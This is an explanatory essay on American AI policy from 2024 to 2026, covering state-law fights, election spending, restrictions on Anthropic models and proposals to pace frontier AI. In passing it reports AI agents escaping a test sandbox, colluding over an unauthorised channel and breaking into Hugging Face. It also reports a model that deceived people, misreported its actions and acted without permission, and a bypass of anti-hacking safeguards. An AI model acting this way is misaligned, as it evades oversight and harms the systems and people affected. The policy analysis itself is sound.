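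Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, although he supported state regulation of AI. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks. He objected to how this bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would have held a large model doing trivial work to the same strict standards as one running a power grid.

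Later events support both sides. DeepSeek's cheap but capable model showed that training cost is a poor measure of ability. But in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials because of its skill at finding flaws in software. That skill would have been dangerous whatever customers had bought the model for, so a rule based only on how people use a model would have missed it. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

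### The case for "little tech"

While California's legislature was debating SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, or "little tech", in *The Little Tech Agenda*. Extending Andreessen's earlier argument about bootleggers, they said that when regulation protects monopolies from newcomers, productivity grows more slowly, living standards stagnate, and politics then becomes a fight over who gets what. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. Eleven days later, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' technology policies and announced that they would back Donald Trump.

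Regulation often does cost small firms proportionally more. The evidence about productivity is weaker, since the American slowdown dates from the early 1970s and economists have proposed many causes for it. The pair also objected that regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups. That complaint fits badly with their attack on big companies, because these purchases are a common way for investors to get paid but make the buyers larger.

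Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, noted that a16z had already put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into one that campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry. The firm invests heavily in that industry. In the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz asked the government not only to remove rules but also to promote nuclear power, automated factories, AI weapons and the immigration of skilled workers, all of which would influence the direction of technology.

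### What the administration promised

Three days after taking office, Trump signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the new order told officials to undo any actions taken under it that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) points out that revoking Biden's order discarded a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect companies' results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Trump's order also said that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", so the administration had a view from its first week on what kind of AI companies should build.

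Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the policy at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and unfairly help established companies. According to The Daily Signal (2025), he promised to keep Big Tech and "little tech" on a level playing field, which is close to what Andreessen and Horowitz had asked for.

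In July the White House published the detailed programme, *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance that America must win by innovating faster, building more infrastructure and leading its allies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text. Many of the recommendations are about speed. Data centres would get quicker environmental permits and access to federal land, and agencies would look for regulations to repeal.

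The plan also identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations such as hospitals, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier, but they saw the delay as partly useful because it gave people time to correct mistakes. The administration wanted a "try-first" culture, with places where firms could test AI under relaxed rules.

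Other recommendations fit the view that protection should come first. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, with enforcement replacing voluntary promises. DARPA would fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government scientists would test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, these recommendations to agencies were not law, and the plan did not make the release of stronger models depend on progress in the protective work.

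### The fight over state laws

In June 2025 Senate Republicans proposed a ten-year halt to state AI laws as part of Trump's tax bill. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that they attached it to $500 million in new funding for extending broadband. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the measure, and that it was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

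Opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* also lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among them. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who worried about children's safety online, made a deal to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, according to Inside Privacy. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt in Congress that year also failed.

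Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed on 11 December, gives several reasons:

- American companies cannot win the race with foreign adversaries under cumbersome rules.
- Fifty different sets of state rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups.
- Some state laws impose ideology. A Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", for example, might force models to give false answers.
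- Some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It required the Justice Department to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and states on the list would lose some of their broadband funds. Agencies had to consider withholding other grants as well. Trump asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

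If 20 states each had an AI law that cost a company $100,000 a year in legal work, the total of $2 million would take 40% of the income of a start-up that earns $5 million, but only 0.002% of the income of a company that earns $100 billion. A legislature can avoid this by exempting small firms, as California did in 2025 by placing the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The argument about start-ups is stronger against Colorado's law, which also covered companies that only used AI for decisions such as hiring.

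Critics doubted that a serious national standard would replace the state laws. NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for preventing states from enforcing their own rules. Under Trump's order, the framework should protect children, copyright and communities and prevent censorship, but the order does not mention catastrophic risks. Stopping state laws before passing a federal one would leave frontier developers with few specific duties. It would also keep states from trying different rules, which can show what works. People who distrust central planners have reason to value that experimentation.

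### Money in the 2026 elections

Backers of a single, light-touch national standard also tried to elect a Congress that would pass one. In August 2025, a16z launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Citation Needed puts the total raised by the committee and two affiliates at $80.8 million.

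Public First, a group that wants stricter rules, organised the opposition. WYSU (2026) reports that in February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Both networks drew mainly on technology money and promoted AI, so they disagreed more about the rules for AI than about whether to build it.

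NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million on the elections and Leading the Future at least $54 million. When the article was published, ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates had won, including Wiener, as had 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, which still had two races undecided. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of its candidates in competitive races lost.

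Its most prominent success came in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost despite $15 million of support from Public First. Its most prominent failure came in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost after its network spent more than $4 million supporting her. Republicans did badly across the country, so her defeat does not prove that voters were rejecting her AI allies. However, two-thirds of voters in an exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

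The backlash did affect how the industry campaigned. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI committees changing tactics because of it, and Brockman backed out of donating a further $25 million in September. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks largely avoided supporting candidates directly in the general election. It also put Andreessen and Horowitz's total contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, although the pair had promised to ignore party.

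### Restrictions on particular companies in 2026

The administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation, but it began to restrict some of them. In late February 2026 it tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal security checks on the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

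Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping hackers. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world’s best AI model* gives conflicting accounts. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that rival models could also find.

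The public evidence about the flaws favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a software vulnerability specialist who read Amazon's paper, thought the techniques mainly helped defenders. But Anthropic had warned that Mythos could be dangerous in hackers' hands, so officials had reason to take any bypass of the safeguards seriously.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to general use, but only American organisations with government approval could use Mythos 5. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the administration's request.

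Some of the sharpest critics usually oppose heavy regulation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the directive baffling because the same government was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said Anthropic had invited controls on frontier models but still saw the action as a serious step toward politicised, central control of computing. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* objected to the secrecy of the process and asked Congress to pass a proper framework.

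Under SB 1047, developers would have known in advance which models were covered and what they had to do. Anthropic instead received a letter on a Friday afternoon with little explanation. Companies can plan for a strict rule more easily than for a sudden order, so such orders may discourage investment more than the laws a16z campaigned against.

The directive may also have weakened security. Anthropic had given defenders a head start by offering Mythos only to selected partners. According to Hendrix, many allied governments were already using it to find weaknesses in critical systems, and the shutdown took it away from them.

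### Sorting the measures

"Acceleration" describes only some of what the administration did or proposed.

| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order | Speed |
| Quicker permits and federal land for data centres | Speed of AI, and so the direction of technology as a whole |
| Lawsuits and funding threats against state AI laws | Speed, and direction where a law covers a particular use |
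| Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Speed in China, and direction if Chinese firms design substitutes |
| Federal purchases only of "objective" models | Direction |
| Support for models that anyone can download and modify | Direction |
| Screening of DNA orders, and research on controlling AI | Direction, toward protection |
| Security checks before release | Direction, by giving defenders time, with a short delay |
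| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both, for two named models |

The table supports the sociologist Alondra Nelson's description of this policy, quoted by Hendrix, as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". The purchasing rule, for example, formally binds only companies that sell to the government, and any customer may set conditions on what it buys. But developers usually train one general model for all their customers, so a condition on federal contracts could affect the answers everyone gets. The administration objected when Colorado's law could have had a similar effect.

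Some of the measures also conflict. The Action Plan encourages companies to publish open models because start-ups and researchers can use them without depending on a large supplier. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and the government could get Fable 5 withdrawn within hours only because Anthropic kept it on servers it controlled.

Competition with China, the administration's main reason for speed, does not justify every measure either, because what matters in that competition is the size of America's lead. Suppose, using invented percentages, that America is 12 months ahead, and over the next two years safety rules slow its progress by 10% while chip controls slow China's by 30%. America then makes as much progress as it would have made in 21.6 months at the old pace, and China makes 16.8 months' worth, so the lead grows to almost 17 months. If America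 instead speeds up by 10% but sells China enough chips to do the same, the lead stays at 12 months. The example shows why Ball found the policy inconsistent. In December 2025, three days before his order against state laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

China's government pursues both speed and direction more openly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its priority areas include science, industry, public services and government. Since 2023, China has also required generative AI to reflect "core socialist values". Like the Action Plan, this programme makes adoption a national goal and sets political requirements for model output, but it relies much more on instructions from the state. Such targets can get a technology into use quickly, but officials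 and companies can also meet them by installing software that nobody needs.

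## The dispute over pacing frontier AI, 2026

While the American and Chinese governments pushed for speed, many of the people who build frontier AI began asking to slow down. In 2025 the demand to stop had come mostly from outside the leading companies. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who research the dangers of AI, called for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. This time the institute set conditions for ending the halt. Scientists would have to broadly agree that superintelligence could be built safely, and the public would have to strongly support building it. The institute did not explain who would decide when scientists agreed. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio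 signed the statement, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but no chief executive of a leading AI company did.

### From the employees' statement to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,386 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that people could gain time if they needed it. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody had a way to slow the whole frontier together.

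People with different views could sign such a modest request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns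 until companies had shared safety standards. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that two Anthropic researchers had recently resigned over the race to build superintelligence.

Amodei had already called for regulation in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal for an agency that could block dangerous models, much as American regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. The agency would have set conditions for releasing models but would not have limited how fast companies could improve them.

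On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

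Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities.

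This is a good answer to what researchers would do with the time, as long as today's models fail in the same ways as their successors will. It is less fair to the people who signed the 2023 letter, who also wanted audits, liability rules and government tracking of compute. These take years to set up, but governments can do so without a capable model to study. If they had started in 2023, more of these measures would have been ready when Amodei needed them.

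His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks already have a similar arrangement with regulators stationed in their offices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict China's access to chips and prevent the theft of American models.

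### What the companies did next

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

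In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a model that deceived people more than its predecessor did, sometimes misreported its own actions, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for an upgrade.

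On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several other measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens who moved earlier.
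- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. Investors did not seem worried about the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced.

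Some observers doubt that Anthropic means to slow down much. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a list of the company's actions compiled by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of compute, devotes a lot of compute to speeding up AI research, and has dropped a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Both lists can be accurate, but Anthropic's compute deals give it a strong reason to want any slowdown to be short.

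The evaluators' access has also fallen short of what the companies promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes this partly to trade secrets. Evaluators matter to the whole plan because rivals have no other good way to know whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace.

### The case against pacing

Trump refused to support a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and six executives instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new official name for AI, "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies would monitor their models, an internal team would check the monitoring, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent committee of the board would receive reports.

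The accord has no legal force, although Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Its use of outside auditors resembles Amodei's first step, but it sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an invitation to signatories to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

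David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, made three arguments against pacing. One is that companies can slow down without being asked if they want to. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the autumn that this is partly true. But OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In Katja Grace's race games, a player facing a moderate risk did best by copying its rival, which requires seeing what the rival is doing. Companies acting alone will therefore probably slow down by weeks, even if they would all prefer a year.

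Sacks also argues that liability already gives the companies a reason to be careful, because they must pay for the damage they cause. Liability works reasonably well for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, with a known victim and modest damage, but poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and he opposes any law that would protect a company from lawsuits merely because it had followed the rules.

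Sacks's strongest argument is that letting companies agree to improve their models more slowly would create a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so the companies might need a waiver. Suppose three companies share most of the market, and each plans to spend $10 billion on a better model to avoid losing customers to the others. If all three agree to wait a year, each saves or postpones that spending and keeps its customers, whether or not anyone is safer. They could also set standards that new competitors would struggle to meet.

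Critics who distrust the industry have a similar worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. He wants government rules instead of self-policing, whereas Sacks wants to leave the companies alone. If a public agency set the limit and enforced it equally, the companies would not need a private deal, although they would still lobby over where to set it.

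Jensen Huang signed the accord as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but he has long disputed Amodei's account of the danger. In 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers make technology safe by working in the open, where others can examine it. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it makes it impossible to recall a dangerous model. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers slowed the growth of compute, so Andreessen's suspicion of people who profit from regulation applies equally to Huang's opposition to it.

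Not all accelerationists oppose pacing. The technology writer Venkatesh Rao has made an accelerationist case for it. One reason to agree with him is that a serious accident could lead to much harsher limits, as accidents did for nuclear power. Suppose pacing slows progress by a fifth for 20 years, leaving 16 years' worth. Full speed would give 20 years' worth, or only five if an accident after five years led governments to stop all further work. If pacing would prevent the accident, it gives more progress on average whenever the chance of an accident at full speed is above about 27%.

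### Limiting the use of AI in AI research

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed proposals for an American slowdown. They work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and aim to reduce existential risk. They describe four options, from the easiest to the hardest to carry out.

| Option | What it limits | What inspectors would check |
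|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones | For example, that all compute goes to serving customers |
| Required shares of compute | Compute left for private research | How companies use their compute, and how capable their models are |
| Cap on models used in AI research | How much AI can help to build its successors | Which models do the research, and how old they are |
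| Risk ceiling | The danger each company creates | Independent risk assessments |

Under the second option, a company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on transparent safety work. If it had used 50% for private research, that share would fall to 5%, a cut of nine-tenths. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so it would have little reason to develop secret improvements there, and inspectors would not have to decide which experiments count as safety research. The weakness is that published safety work can also make models more capable, and competitors could use it.

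The third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time, perhaps nine months, after its training finished. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much weaker version. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones.

The effect depends on how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's best models went from four-minute tasks to twelve-hour tasks in two years, so the length of task they could manage doubled about every 3.2 months. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI does all the research and that the rate of progress is proportional to the abilities of the models doing it. If companies must wait L months before using a model for research, abilities grow at a rate g that satisfies

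g = k × e^(−gL)

where k is the growth rate with no wait. The table assumes that the newest model can complete twelve-hour tasks.

| Wait before use in AI research | Tasks the research model can do at first | Time for abilities to double if AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 3.2 months |
| 14 days | 10.9 hours | 3.5 months |
| 60 days | 7.8 hours | 4.4 months |
| 90 days | 6.3 hours | 4.9 months |
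| 9 months | 1.7 hours | 7.4 months |

If people did all the research, the wait would make no difference. The rule has more effect as AI does more of it, which is when Amodei expects the danger to grow. A nine-month wait would also give people more time to detect a model that might sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

Such a rule would slow frontier AI, but it is also a choice of direction, because it restricts one use of a model and leaves others alone. A hospital could use a new model to look for treatments on the day it was released, while the developer would have to wait to use the same model to design a replacement. This would preserve more of the benefits of current AI than a full pause. The rule would also delay automated safety research unless it made an exception, which would require inspectors to distinguish safety research from research that makes models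 more capable. Other uses could also be hard to classify. An agent that helps a company run its chips more efficiently may both cut customers' bills and speed up training.

The fourth option would regulate danger directly. Companies could move faster if they had strong evidence of safety, and would gain from choosing a safer but less efficient method. But Lifland and colleagues' example of a ceiling, 1% existential risk a month, is much looser than it sounds. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe would be 11% within a year and 45% within five years. If three companies each separately posed a 1% monthly risk, the chance within a year would be about 30%. Risk assessments also rely on judgment, so the system would be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse.

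### A measure for the frontier

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score is better. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores and the abilities that appeared with them.

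| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached |

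Pachocki wants companies to agree on a score they will not pass until they can monitor AI much better. He does not know which abilities will appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, and nobody predicted the earlier abilities from the scores. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes the limit hard to set. He has not proposed a number or a date.

Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. If governments limited only perplexity, companies would probably focus more on later training, and models could become more dangerous without breaking the rule. Lifland and colleagues would instead use a combined index of tests, some private so that companies could not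 train for them.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the scores directly comparable. An inspector could avoid part of the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and adjusting for token length.

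On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how much more capable superintelligence becomes than people, as well as how quickly developers build it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they fear that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote. The capability limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

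OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among companies, and it does not settle who would check them or what would happen to one that broke the agreement. Sacks's warning about a cartel therefore applies to it more than to Amodei's plan. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei asked for a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
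- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a rule that blocks models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved enough to match.

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. Mowshowitz would like him to clarify whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined. His answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

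### How far China would catch up

In December ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated how an American slowdown would affect the race with China. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work. ChinaTalk calls this following "drafting". Companies can do it by training on the answers of American models (distillation), copying proven techniques, buying training data after it becomes cheaper, or stealing secrets.

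The first figure comes mainly from the research group Epoch, which compares the dates when companies released models of similar ability. The second relies on work by the think tank IFP. American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which IFP converts into a lead of 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap.

A simple model shows why drafting matters. Suppose American companies slow to half their present speed while Chinese companies keep working at full speed. Without drafting, the gap after t months would be 13 − t/2 months of progress at today's pace. If drafting always halves the gap, it would be 6.5 − t/4.

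| How China depends on American work | Gap now | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its future progress is independent | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | China leads by 5.5 |
| Drafting always closes half the gap | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Drafting has already stopped and the gap has widened | 13 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

In the second row, America could keep its lead for a little over two years, twice as long as in the first. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that pacing would shrink the lead but not necessarily eliminate it. But two years at half speed would delay dangerous abilities by only one year, the lower end of the extra time Amodei wants. A longer delay would require an agreement with China, or tighter controls that slowed Chinese companies too.

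ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring American companies to test finished models for six more months before release. Chinese companies would then have to wait longer for new models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen. The rule would give the public more protection from misuse, but it would not slow AI-driven research, because capabilities inside American laboratories would keep rising at the same speed.

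These estimates have several weak points. IFP's conversion of compute into time implies that the combined effect of more compute and better methods grows about thirteenfold a year. If that growth were only fourfold, the same advantage in compute would equal a lead of 24 months. Epoch's comparison uses release dates, but American companies often keep their best models private for months. The ChinaTalk article suggests adding about two months to the lead for this reason. The longer lead is less consistent with IFP's calculation.

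An average can also hide differences between abilities. Chinese companies seem to have copied coding skills most heavily, and they are closest to the American frontier in coding. In February Anthropic attributed about 13 million of 16 million suspicious exchanges by Chinese companies to one campaign aimed mainly at coding by agents. China may therefore be less than six months behind in coding, the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement because AI research is largely software work.

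Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the situation in the third row of the table becomes more realistic and the case for slowing down alone gets stronger. Romero reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from the governance of AI. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that charge easy to understand, and it may make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. But after a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side find out what the other is doing.

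### Voters and Congress

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. These answers do not show how much people would give up to slow it. Someone who wants fewer AI-written adverts and someone who fears human extinction could both say AI is developing too fast but want very different laws.

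The local votes on data centres in November had more direct consequences. Nearly all of the 41 ballots went against the industry. Residents can oppose a data centre because of its noise, electricity and water use, or effect on their bills, so these were not votes on superintelligence. Local refusals can still slow the growth of compute, but they affect chips that run a hospital's software as well as chips that train frontier models, and companies can build elsewhere.

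The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued for a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear from experts and discuss a question before making recommendations. An assembly could consider trade-offs that a poll leaves out, and its members would not need donations from AI companies to win an election. It would also suit Altman's view that society must decide how much smarter than people AI should become. But the process could be slow. France's assembly on the end of life met from December 2022 to April 2023, and the National Assembly first passed a bill on assisted dying in May 2025. An assembly on AI would probably do better to set general aims, such as how much risk is acceptable, than to choose limits for particular models.

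The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections improved the prospects for federal rules. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI policy. The main proposals still differed over how much power states should keep. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic, based on a proposal called the Frontier Act, would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to Calvin, it would also have made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei's November essay is more favourable to the states, calling for any federal law to set a minimum standard that they can exceed in most areas.

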